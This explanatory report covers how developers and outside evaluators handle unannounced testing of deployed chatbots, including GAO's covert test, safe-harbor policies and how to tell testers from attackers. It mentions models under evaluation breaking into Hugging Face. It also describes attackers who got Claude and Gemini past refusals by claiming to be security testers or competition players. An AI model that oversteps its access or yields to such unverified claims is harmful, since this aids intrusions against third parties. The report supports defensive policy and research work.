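# Unauthorised and unannounced testing of deployed AI models: how developers and outside evaluators coordinate

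## Who tests deployed AI models, and with whose permission

People outside AI companies often test AI models, some under contract, some under a standing invitation and some without telling anyone. A model's developer is the company that trains it and controls access to it. A deployed model is one that people outside that company can use through an app, through an interface for programs (an API) or by downloading the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. To find out whether a deployed model will help with something dangerous, a tester usually has to ask it for something dangerous, so even a careful test can look to the developer much like preparation for a crime.

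In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, ran a test of this sort on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, four widely used chatbots. They asked each one for help with planning an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two of the chatbots, picked at random, got a scenario in which a bomb kills many people, and the other two got an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four responded at some point by refusing requests, deleting text or suspending accounts. The investigators used common techniques to bypass them and got what they needed from each chatbot in under twelve hours.

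GAO had not told any of the developers that it was testing their models. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one company later discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. Its representatives classed about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. During the testing, that company would have seen an account ask for help with an attack, receive a refusal and try again. A developer cannot tell from such requests whether the sender is an auditor, a graduate student or someone who intends to carry out an attack. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO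 could not determine whether that was a safety measure or an error.

Some alarming requests come from people who intend harm. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT знає, як створити біологічну зброю?* ("Does ChatGPT know how to make a biological weapon?") retells a Wall Street Journal report on requests to ChatGPT, most of them about poisons. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, concluded that the requests came from real malicious users and not from internal tests, and it blocked the senders. Ruling out internal tests does not rule out tests by outsiders, though OpenAI may have had other grounds for its conclusion. AFP's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026) describes a harder case. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over usage linked to violent activity, but it did not tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. Eight months later the person behind the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British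 Columbia.

### Policies, filters and bans

A developer has several ways of keeping a deployed model from doing harm. A usage policy sets out what users may not do. Google's, for instance, bars them from generating outputs that encourage or enable dangerous activities. Training teaches the model to refuse some requests. A misuse filter, which is separate software, screens requests and answers and stops the ones that look harmful. Through account enforcement, the developer slows, suspends or bans accounts that seem to break the policy. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told GAO that it layers several protections because it assumes any single one can fail.

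Testing a deployed model's safeguards means trying to get past them, which often breaches the developer's usage policy. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues described this problem in a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. At that time, the terms of service for popular models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into the models' weaknesses. Developers could close a researcher's account for doing it, often with no formal appeal process. Researchers who needed the same account for other work therefore had a good reason to avoid such research, whether or not anyone would have sued them.

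In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In second-party evaluation, it hires someone else to do so. In third-party evaluation, strictly speaking, the tester has no such tie to the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly distinguishes internal, contracted and third-party work, and credits third-party evaluation with independence and scale, since thousands of people are willing to do it. In everyday use, "third-party evaluator" now usually means anyone outside the developer who tests its model, with or without a contract. OpenAI, for example, uses "third party" for assessors who sign its non-disclosure agreements and whom it offers to pay.

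### Permission and knowledge

The wide sense covers testers in very different positions, so it is more useful to classify them by whether the developer permits the test and whether it knows the test is happening. A developer that contracts with a tester permits the test and knows about it. A developer can also permit testing by publishing a general permission, but then it may not know who is using it or when. An authorised test is one that the developer has permitted in either way. An unannounced test is one that nobody has told the developer about, and it may or may not be authorised.

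Developers' own publications describe tests that they both permitted and knew about. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside teams tested GPT-5 for skills such as hacking and laboratory planning, using early versions of the model and in some cases with its safety measures removed. This was pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its public release. The developer nearly always permits and knows about such tests, because outsiders normally cannot reach an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, whereas anyone with an account can test a released one.

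Bug bounty programmes, in which a company rewards whoever reports a flaw, are the usual example of a company permitting tests without knowing about them. The company typically learns of a test when the report arrives. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the security firm Intigriti spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in bounties. The chatbots belonged to businesses that had put AI on their websites, not necessarily to AI developers, but the arrangement is the same. Among developers, Cohere by 2024 generally permitted stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API, so long as the tester disclosed the flaws properly.

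GAO's test was unannounced, and no developer had agreed to it. Google told the auditors that it expects users to follow its usage policy, which does not appear to grant permission. In press accounts of their replies, however, the companies criticized GAO's method and hardly objected to its failure to ask. They may have thought that complaining about permission would look bad for a company whose product had just helped plan a bombing, or they may not have minded.

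The remaining category is tests that the developer knows about but does not permit. Longpre and colleagues recount that when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. By then OpenAI knew of the tests and objected to them. Cases in which a test continues after the developer has learned of it and refused permission are harder to find, presumably because the developer can close the tester's account. Developers may also learn of a test only after it has begun. GAO started its test in secret but interviewed officials at all four companies before publishing, and the developers discussed individual prompts.

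### Why test without warning

GAO used covert tests long before chatbots existed. *Investigative Operations*, an earlier GAO account of that work, describes investigators who carried counterfeit documents, posed as employees of a licensed company and crossed the northern and southern US borders with the type of radioactive material that could be used in a dirty bomb. The argument for secrecy was that it gave Congress evidence of how agencies cope under "live" conditions. After such an operation, the investigators tell the agency that it was tested, share the results and, where necessary, suggest remedies.

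The same reasoning applies to AI models, perhaps more strongly, because the product a customer gets is not fixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes providers updating a model halfway through a test, or swapping in a weaker or compressed version without notice when their servers are overloaded. Treatment can also depend on the account. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, told GAO that its moderation differs between users, and that the paid US accounts in the test counted as lower risk than free or foreign ones. An evaluator using a special account may therefore test something different from what ordinary customers get. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, said at a 2024 workshop that red teaming (testing by simulated attack) works better the more closely it mimics real use, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party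 Evaluations* (2024).

A developer also cannot prepare for a test it does not expect, or limit how long someone spends testing the public product. Announced tests can be very short. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites a disclosure by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous biological skills. According to the disclosure, OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs twenty or more business days.

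A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behaviour. Keeping the test secret from the developer does not prevent this, and a clumsy covert test could trigger it as easily as an announced one.

A successful unannounced test proves that a failure can happen to a customer, which is worth knowing about a safeguard. It is much weaker evidence of how often the failure happens or how much it matters. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured what the chatbots added to knowledge a user could get without them, and that different scenarios made the chatbots impossible to compare. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO agreed that the tests did not support comparisons, captured one point in time, and had too few trials for statistical significance.

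Another weakness is that results can be out of date by the time they are published. GAO tested in spring and released its findings on November 18. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) notes that OpenAI told reporters the tests had used an older ChatGPT. That may well be true, but it is hard for an outsider to check. Developers also find it harder to repair a fault that they cannot reproduce. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail that would let it repeat the results.

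### What it costs

Unannounced tests cause problems, mostly for people other than the tester. The most obvious problem is false alarms. Staff who investigate an auditor's fake bomb plot have less time for real threats, and if the company reports the plot, the police could end up investigating a researcher. Dismissing a real threat as a test is worse, and moderators may become more likely to do so once they know that a fair share of alarming traffic comes from testers. The Tumbler Ridge account is a reminder that such traffic can also come from someone dangerous.

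If a developer goes easy on anyone who claims to be doing research, attackers will make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues, who want developers to promise good-faith researchers protection from lawsuits and bans (a safe harbor), accept that telling researchers from attackers is the difficult part. They also argue that strict enforcement deters people who worry about losing their accounts, but not criminals with many throwaway ones, so flaws stay open to those who would exploit them. Both arguments seem right, and which one matters more depends largely on how well a developer can tell testers from attackers in practice.

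Testing can also harm bystanders. One of De Ceukelaire's techniques used a feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat to send a phishing message from the company's own address. A careless test of this on a live system could send a fraudulent email to a stranger. The danger is greater with models that act on their own. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI itself was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Publication can do harm too, so GAO withheld its prompts and bypass methods.

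### The testers

Government institutes have some of the best access. OpenAI works with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' model-testing bodies. *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* (Rozen and Godoy, Reuters) reports that a programme that lets US government scientists assess unreleased models has expanded to include those three companies. Government bodies are not guaranteed such access, however, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) used the same products as the public.

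Specialist non-profits, including METR, SecureBio, Palisade Research and Transluce, also test deployed models. Those that work with developers may get access to early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, or the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This access depends on the developers' goodwill. METR has disclosed that working with unreleased models and using AI products without paying for all the computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It otherwise takes no payment from them.

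Commercial firms are newer to testing and may end up closer to the developers than any other outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to "embedding" outside evaluators with privileges like those of employees. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. Developers also hire individual experts. David Relman, a biosecurity specialist at Stanford, tested a chatbot before release for a company he will not name, according to Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*. The company made some changes at his suggestion, but he thought they were insufficient.

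Academics mostly test models from outside, through an ordinary account or a paid API. That is enough for plenty of research, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work that found many rigorous audits need more than sending requests and reading answers. Developers decide who gets this further access. Outside testers may not even know which version of a model they are testing. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), an academic test of whether the chatbot would help with surveillance, ends with a request that providers disclose model versions and settings in their public products.

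Journalists and campaign groups have the same access as any customer, which suits their aim of testing what customers get. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published tests of ten chatbots in which researchers had posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, AFP reported. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the issue. Google said the researchers had tested an older model that no longer ran Gemini.

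Individual security researchers have the least formal position. Some work through bounties, but there are few established procedures otherwise. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that conventional penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a computer system, has settled rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when. For AI models, his practice was to write a paper and put it online. A flaw in a model's API affects the developer and every business that has built a product on it, and he could not say which of them a researcher should contact first.

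## How a developer can recognise an unannounced test and respond to it

A developer that notices an alarming series of requests rarely knows at first who sent them, but it can stop the danger early and settle the sender's identity once it has some evidence. It can respond in eight steps, in which it detects the activity, limits it, preserves the logs, contacts the account holder through a separate channel, verifies identity and permission, decides what to do, records the reason and hears any appeal. Anthropic's published policies cover detection, limits, the grounds for a ban and appeals, and the company also has a form of identity verification. The other steps are recommendations, some adapted from banking, where public authorities oversee secret tests of a firm's defences.

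### From the first alert to a saved log

Detection starts from prompts, answers and whatever the developer knows about the account, and it should produce an alert that includes a reason. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) describes a Safeguards Team that builds detection and monitoring to enforce the company's policies. A single request often provides too little evidence. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the account. Detection can flag harmless people and miss a harmful project whose parts look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which someone was buying goods for Russian defence customers, but each quote request and supplier search seemed mundane.

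Some signs point weakly towards a test. An evaluator usually wants to know how often a safeguard fails, so it may send one request dozens of times with small changes, and it has little use for the answers after counting them. Someone with a real project is more likely to come back and ask what went wrong. Anthropic reports that a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why it had failed. However, a good covert test imitates a real user, and attackers also repeat themselves until something works.

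A reviewer or an automatic rule then responds to the alert by restricting the account. Under its Usage Policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, Anthropic may slow, suspend or terminate a user's access and block or modify the model's outputs. If the activity might be a test, the developer should choose the narrowest limit that stops the danger, such as blocking the dangerous subject but leaving the account otherwise working. If the activity is reaching someone else's systems, the developer should cut it off at once, because the owner suffers the same harm whoever is responsible.

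Limits can also do damage. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing, so one careless tester at a university could interrupt everybody's work. Silent changes to a model's answers can mislead testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outside tester often cannot tell whether a filter caught the request, the model declined it or the user interface cut the answer short. That tester may then publish a result about the wrong safeguard.

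Before anyone deletes anything, the developer should copy the prompts, answers, filter decisions and model version, along with timestamps. Both sides can then check this record if they later disagree about what happened, for instance about why parts of a chat history disappeared, as they did in the GAO test. Anthropic lets banned users delete their own accounts, so a developer with a similar rule has to make its copy early. Few employees should be able to open these logs, since they may contain private conversations and working instructions for something dangerous.

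### Asking who is behind the account

The developer should next contact the account holder outside the account, for example by calling their security office on a number it has looked up itself. The account holder may confirm the test, deny it or not reply. A denial is very useful, because the account holder may be a victim and can explain that the requests came from someone else. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a program access to a model, and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anthropic notes that stealing a key also gives the thief cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

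A banned user starts Anthropic's appeal process by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. This is convenient, but by itself it only shows that the sender controls the account.

Asking a suspected tester may not work, because a covert tester has good reason not to answer. GAO would have been very unlikely to confirm a secret test halfway through. The contact details may also belong to an attacker, who would then learn that the developer has noticed. The developer can limit this harm by sending a short, neutral question with a deadline and giving no hint of what its filters caught.

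Verification has to establish both whether the person is who they claim to be and whether the developer has permitted this test. An employer or an identity document can help confirm identity. Confirming permission requires a contract, a published general permission or an entry in a register of tests. Anthropic's *Safeguards* lists identity verification, a Cyber Verification Program and exceptions to the Usage Policy among its help topics, so at least one developer has some of the means to make these checks.

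A developer should judge separately whether a tester is a genuine researcher and whether the test is authorised, because a genuine researcher may have no permission and a tester with permission may go beyond its scope. Even a real record of security work does not prove good intentions. One extortionist whom Anthropic investigated claimed to have collected legitimate bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a check of past bounties would have made this person look respectable.

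### Attackers who claimed to be testing

The best-known false claim comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced it that they were using it for defensive testing. In Anthropic's shorter public summary, the operators instead told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both versions, the operators made the claim to the model, which could not check it.

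The claim gave the group more time. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Its staff then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they identified them, notifying affected organisations where appropriate and coordinating with the authorities. Nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone contacted the supposed security firms, and by then the intrusions were probably enough evidence against the claim.

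A hacker who attacked Mexican government agencies over about a month from December 2025 told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty. Claims Journal (2026) reports the case from research by Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that published the research on the day it announced its funding. The state of Jalisco denied a breach and the national electoral institute said it had found none, but Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. According to a transcript from Gambit, when the hacker asked for logs to be deleted, Claude replied that in legitimate bug bounty work "you don't need to hide your actions". The hacker later got past Claude's refusals.

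Google has seen attackers pose as players in capture-the-flag competitions, in which people practise breaking into systems set up for that purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an actor linked to China who asked Gemini about weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini refused, then helped after the actor claimed to be in such a competition. An Iranian state-sponsored group claimed to be students with a final project or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity. By February 2026, Google was treating the researcher or competition story as a recurring one, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google concedes that the same prompts would have been harmless from a real player, so stricter filters against this story will probably refuse some real players too.

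Anthropic and Google found most of these cases themselves, and Gambit found the Mexican one. Somebody had to notice each case and choose to publish it, so the cases don't show what share of attackers claim to be testing, or how many were never caught.

### What a claim is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why a developer should give a claim so little weight. Suppose the developer's filters flag 1,200 accounts, belonging to 1,000 ordinary users, 160 testers and 40 attackers. Leaving the ordinary users aside for now, the odds that a flagged account belongs to a tester rather than an attacker are 160 to 40, or 4:1. If 60% of the testers and 50% of the attackers claim to be testing, 96 testers and 20 attackers make the claim. The claim therefore raises the odds only slightly, to 4.8:1.

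By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the share of testers who make the claim and divided by the share of attackers who make it, so 4 × 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 4.8. A claim is strong evidence only if testers make it far more often than attackers do, and anybody can type one. A verified credential is harder to get. If 60% of testers hold one and only 1% of attackers do, the odds among holders are 4 × 0.60 ÷ 0.01, or 240:1.

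| Accounts (all figures invented) | Testers | Attackers | Odds of tester to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged testers and attackers | 160 | 40 | 4:1 |
| Claim to be testing | 96 | 20 | 4.8:1 |
| Make no such claim | 64 | 20 | 3.2:1 |
| Hold a verified credential | 96 | 0.4 | 240:1 |
| Hold no credential | 64 | 39.6 | about 1.6:1 |

(The 0.4 is an average. It means two attackers with a credential in every five batches of this size.)

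A claim could even become evidence against the person making it. If attackers learn that the claim works and all 40 start making it, the odds among claimants fall to 96 to 40, or 2.4:1, which is worse than the odds before anyone claimed anything. Credentials can also become less reliable. If theft or fraud raises the share of attackers who have one from 1% to 10%, the odds among credential holders drop from 240:1 to 24:1.

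The bottom row of the table shows that testers still outnumber attackers among those without a credential, so its absence is a poor reason to ban anyone. Most of the 1,000 ordinary users presumably have no credential either, because a novelist or a curious teenager has no reason to apply for one. A developer that banned all 1,200 accounts would remove 40 attackers and 1,160 other people.

### Decisions, reasons and appeals

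The reviewer now has the log, the account holder's reply or silence, and the results of verification. The reviewer may decide to restore access, keep a limit in place, ban the account or tell the police. That decision should weigh the possible harm as well as the odds, because the harm differs so much between requests. A 1-in-240 chance of helping an attacker may be tolerable for a common software flaw and far too high for a dangerous virus. Anthropic's published reasons for banning an account are repeated violations of the Usage Policy, creation of the account from an unsupported location, and violations of the terms of service, none of which depends on whether the user was running a test.

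A reviewer can mistakenly ban a tester or let an attacker continue. Under pressure, reviewers will tend to avoid whichever mistake caused trouble last, which makes the other more likely. After a case like Tumbler Ridge, that probably means more bans and more calls to the police, some of them about testers.

Recording the reason for a ban takes little effort but is easy to skip. The reviewer should write down the rule the account broke, the evidence, any claim to be testing and what the developer did to check that claim, rather than just "policy violation". Without these details, the person who hears an appeal has to start again, and the developer cannot count how many testers it has banned.

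A user who appeals a ban supplies an explanation, and the developer either restores the account or confirms the ban. Anthropic's Safeguards Team both enforces the policy and investigates appeals, and the company warns that replies currently take longer than normal. Users can email about a warning they think is mistaken, and members of an organisation on hold can ask for a review.

Anthropic reports that from January to June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the previous six months, it reports 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%, which could reflect more mistaken bans, more generous reviews or both. An Anthropic study of malicious cyber activity covered 832 banned accounts over a year, so very few of the bans may involve security testing.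 Anthropic publishes no separate figures for testers, so outsiders can't tell how well its appeals process works for them.

### Researchers who lost their accounts

Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts during good-faith work, without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. They cite a 2024 account by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen. Southen is also one of the paper's authors, so this is partly first-hand testimony from an interested party. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), several of the same researchers list suspending people who report flaws among the ways AI companies often block safety research. Their review of seven major developers had found none with comprehensive protection for outside research. In a more recent but milder case, a company suspended a GAO investigator's account after the testing had ended.

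This evidence shows that suspensions happen but gives little basis for saying how often. Longpre and colleagues based much of their account of the effects on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They describe researchers who wait to see what happens to the first person to try something, or who choose tamer questions, and both effects are plausible. A developer would not see this loss in its appeal figures, because a researcher who avoids the test has nothing to appeal against.

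The same paper proposes two remedies. Developers could let trusted universities or non-profits authorise researchers' accounts, so that part of the checking happens before the test. Or they could offer transparent recourse to researchers whose accounts they suspend, which would improve the procedure's last two steps. The first remedy would probably prevent more harm, because a researcher who wins an appeal after a month may have lost the experiment, but it does less for researchers without institutional backing.

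### What the model should do with a claim

Most claims of authorisation reach the model before any employee sees them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, notes that Claude usually cannot verify whom it is talking to. It therefore asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response for that whole group. A stated reason can make a harmless reading more likely and can shift responsibility to a user who lies. But some help is so dangerous that Claude should refuse it even if only one sender in a million would misuse it. By that standard, Claude could reasonably explain a common software flaw to someone who claims to be authorised, but should refuse to help with a weapon of mass destruction whatever the sender claims. The constitution also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from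 Anthropic.

The Model Spec for OpenAI's models ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that built the app, then the user's. A user does not gain a higher rank by claiming it in the chat. Permission for testing should therefore come through a channel the user cannot write to, such as a setting the developer has attached to the account. If a prompt says that a test is authorised, the model should still allow only what it would have allowed that user without the claim.

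The model can still check the rest of the conversation against a claim, as Claude did when the supposed bounty hunter wanted logs deleted. This is a useful supplement, but the Mexican case shows its limits. An attacker who learns which detail exposed the story can leave it out next time.

### How banks keep a test secret from their own defenders

Security testers use the term "deconfliction" for checking whether suspicious activity belongs to a known test. Banks have a well-developed way of doing this without trusting anyone's claim. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how hired testers attack a financial firm's live systems in imitation of real hackers. A few people inside the firm, called the control team, know about the test, but the firm's defenders, called the blue team, do not. CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme for UK firms, also relies on a small control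 group.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the control team as small as possible, with enough knowledge of the firm's systems and enough authority to make critical decisions. The team usually includes a senior executive, and its leader needs a back-up who is available at all times. It works separately from both the attackers and the defenders. A test manager from the public authority works closely with the team and must approve its members.

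When the defenders notice the attack, they will probably treat it as real and escalate it, which is part of what the test measures. The control team lets this continue unless it would do unwanted damage to the business or draw in outsiders. If the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or file a police report, the team's leader pauses the test and resolves the problem while revealing as little as possible. If the firm inappropriately tells its defenders about the test, the authority may withhold the attestation that the test took place. After the test, under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the defenders report what they detected at each step of the attack, with log entries and a timeline that matches their actions to the testers'.

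Much of this would suit an AI developer that has agreed to a test but wants a realistic measure of its safeguards. A control team of two or three people could know the accounts and dates, while the moderators handle the traffic as usual. Before a moderator reports a user to the police or bans an entire organisation, a senior reviewer would ask the control team whether the activity belongs to a test. The moderators would never have to judge whether someone claiming to be a tester is telling the truth, and an attacker would gain nothing by making that claim. Comparing the testers' logs with the developer's afterwards would also reveal the requests that the filters missed, which a list of suspended accounts would not include.

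A bank, however, normally goes through such a test only about once every three years. The attack phase lasts 14 or 15 weeks, and the control team's leader can expect to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on it. A large AI developer may have many unconnected testers on its service on any given day, among millions of accounts that it bans for other reasons. Its control team could answer questions about a few serious cases but not look at every alert, so the developer would have to decide in advance which actions require a check.

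The larger difference is that a bank's management has consented to the test and put someone in charge of it. Nobody at the developer knows about a test like GAO's, so if moderators asked a control team, it would truthfully answer that it had no such test on its list. The moderators might then become more confident that the tester is an attacker. A developer should therefore treat a "no" from its control team as meaning only that the test is not one of the developer's own.

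An evaluator could tell an outside body about a covert test in advance, much as the public authority knows about a bank's test. The developer would then ask that body before taking a drastic step. This proposal would work only if the body kept the test secret until the developer asked, and then answered within hours. If a researcher tells nobody about a test, the developer has only the log, the account holder's reply and the appeal.

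## Permission for researchers who have no contract

A researcher who has no contract with a developer can rely only on what the developer has promised to researchers in general. These promises can include a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to close or restrict their accounts. A developer can offer one without the other, so a researcher with only the legal promise may be safe from a lawsuit but still lose the account the research depends on.

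### What a developer promises and who judges good faith

Longpre and colleagues drafted wording for both promises in 2024. Under the legal promise, the developer agrees not to bring claims against good-faith researchers, to treat their work as authorised under US computer-misuse law, and to waive any terms of use that would forbid it. If someone else sues a researcher, the developer will make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, researchers test only the systems within scope, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting services or harming users. A researcher who comes across other people's data must stop testing, report the problem immediately and delete every copy.

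In the technical promise, the developer makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts that follow the same rules. It also agrees to have research proposals reviewed independently, to hear appeals, to reinstate researchers it has penalised by mistake, and not to limit research because the findings might hurt the company. This promise is weaker than the legal one, and probably has to be, because automatic enforcement can act on an account before anyone has looked at it, while a company's lawyers consider a lawsuit before they file it.

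Neither promise protects researchers much if the developer alone decides who acted in good faith. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. Longpre and colleagues wanted someone other than the developer to decide. A researcher facing a lawsuit would have to justify the testing in court, and one facing a ban would ideally be able to appeal to an independent reviewer.

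The bounty company HackerOne similarly says in its *Safe Harbor* that an organisation should not decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith, or withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides cannot agree, they should look to best practices and standards. But HackerOne does not name anyone to settle the dispute, so a stubborn company could presumably act on its own reading until a court ruled against it.

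### The 2024 proposal and the open letter

Longpre and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024, together with a comparison of seven companies. They looked for legal protection that covered safety research as well as security research. Security researchers try to find ways to break into accounts or steal data, while safety researchers test whether a model will say or do things it should not, such as helping to plan an attack.

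| Developer, early 2024 | Legal protection for research | Appeal against enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its own discretion | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy only, at its own discretion | None found |
| Cohere | No safe harbor, but stress tests allowed if disclosed | None found |
| Google | None found | None found |
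| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

OpenAI had recently added model-vulnerability research and academic safety research to its safe harbor, after reading an early draft of the paper, but the limits of the protected work remained ambiguous. An appeal process did not necessarily help much. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had one but suspended researchers more often than any other company, as far as the researchers knew.

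Stanford HAI counts over 350 signatories to the open letter that accompanied the proposal. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's requests for a legal safe harbor for research that follows established rules on disclosing flaws, and for independent reviewers to assess researchers' applications. Independent review would protect researchers from unjustified suspensions and keep companies from choosing their own evaluators.

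*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, June 2024) took the argument to US policymakers, pointing out that Congress had encouraged companies to offer bounties and protection for security research but had done nothing comparable for AI safety research. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies had promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. More than a year later, Stanford HAI found that the companies had kept this promise unevenly, with some paying for reports of security flaws but few protecting safety research. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* endorsed safe harbors for third-party evaluators as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

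### What developers permit now

OpenAI's rules have, if anything, become more explicit about forbidding uninvited tests. A late-2025 copy of its *Usage Policies* lists "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" among the forbidden uses. OpenAI also warns in the current policies that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. These rules fit poorly with the safe harbor for academic safety research it announced in 2024. A careful researcher would ask which rule applies before starting, though Longpre and colleagues once emailed OpenAI a similar question and got no answer.

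OpenAI has programmes for outside researchers it has selected. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a network of outside red-teamers. The company vets applicants, commissions the tests and can choose which members to use. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate programme on AI safety and misuse. Researchers in either programme cannot decide on their own to test the product.

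Anthropic's disclosure policy permits good-faith security research done solely to find flaws to report. Researchers may do only what is "minimally required" to show that a flaw exists, and must not take or delete data. This limit suits website flaws, since one successful break-in proves that a flaw exists, but it suits tests of a model's refusals much less well. If a safeguard fails in one of every 100 independent attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and many more to estimate the failure rate.

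Anthropic's Usage Policy exceptions and its Cyber Verification Program may allow more. In a verified-access programme, a developer checks who someone is and what they do, then lets them make requests it would block from other users. This could spare security professionals a good deal of trouble. But it gives the developer a say in who tests its model, and approval for defensive security work might not cover someone testing whether the model helps with poisons.

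Google offers no general exemption, judging by its reply to GAO. Meta's safe harbor in 2024 covered problems such as extracting training data from its Llama 2 model, but it would not have protected a researcher who got the model to produce hate speech.

This preference for security flaws extends well beyond the largest companies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 firms selling AI products. Of these, 40% ran bug bounties, about 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 36% had no public channel for reports. Companies that provide models did better, with only 8% lacking a channel, but just under half of them mentioned AI flaws or put AI products in scope.

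Policies that did address AI mostly accepted reports of problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 90% of these policies covered model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) and 71% covered prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model. Fewer covered harmful outputs, at 45%, or jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its own refusals), at 27%. Most of the real-world AI incidents in the study concerned harmful content, so the policies tend to invite reports of less common problems.

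Piao and colleagues also found a safe-harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not. But such a clause does little to protect someone studying jailbreaks if the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope.

### HackerOne's 2026 safe harbor

HackerOne (2026) tried to fill this gap on January 20 with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work.

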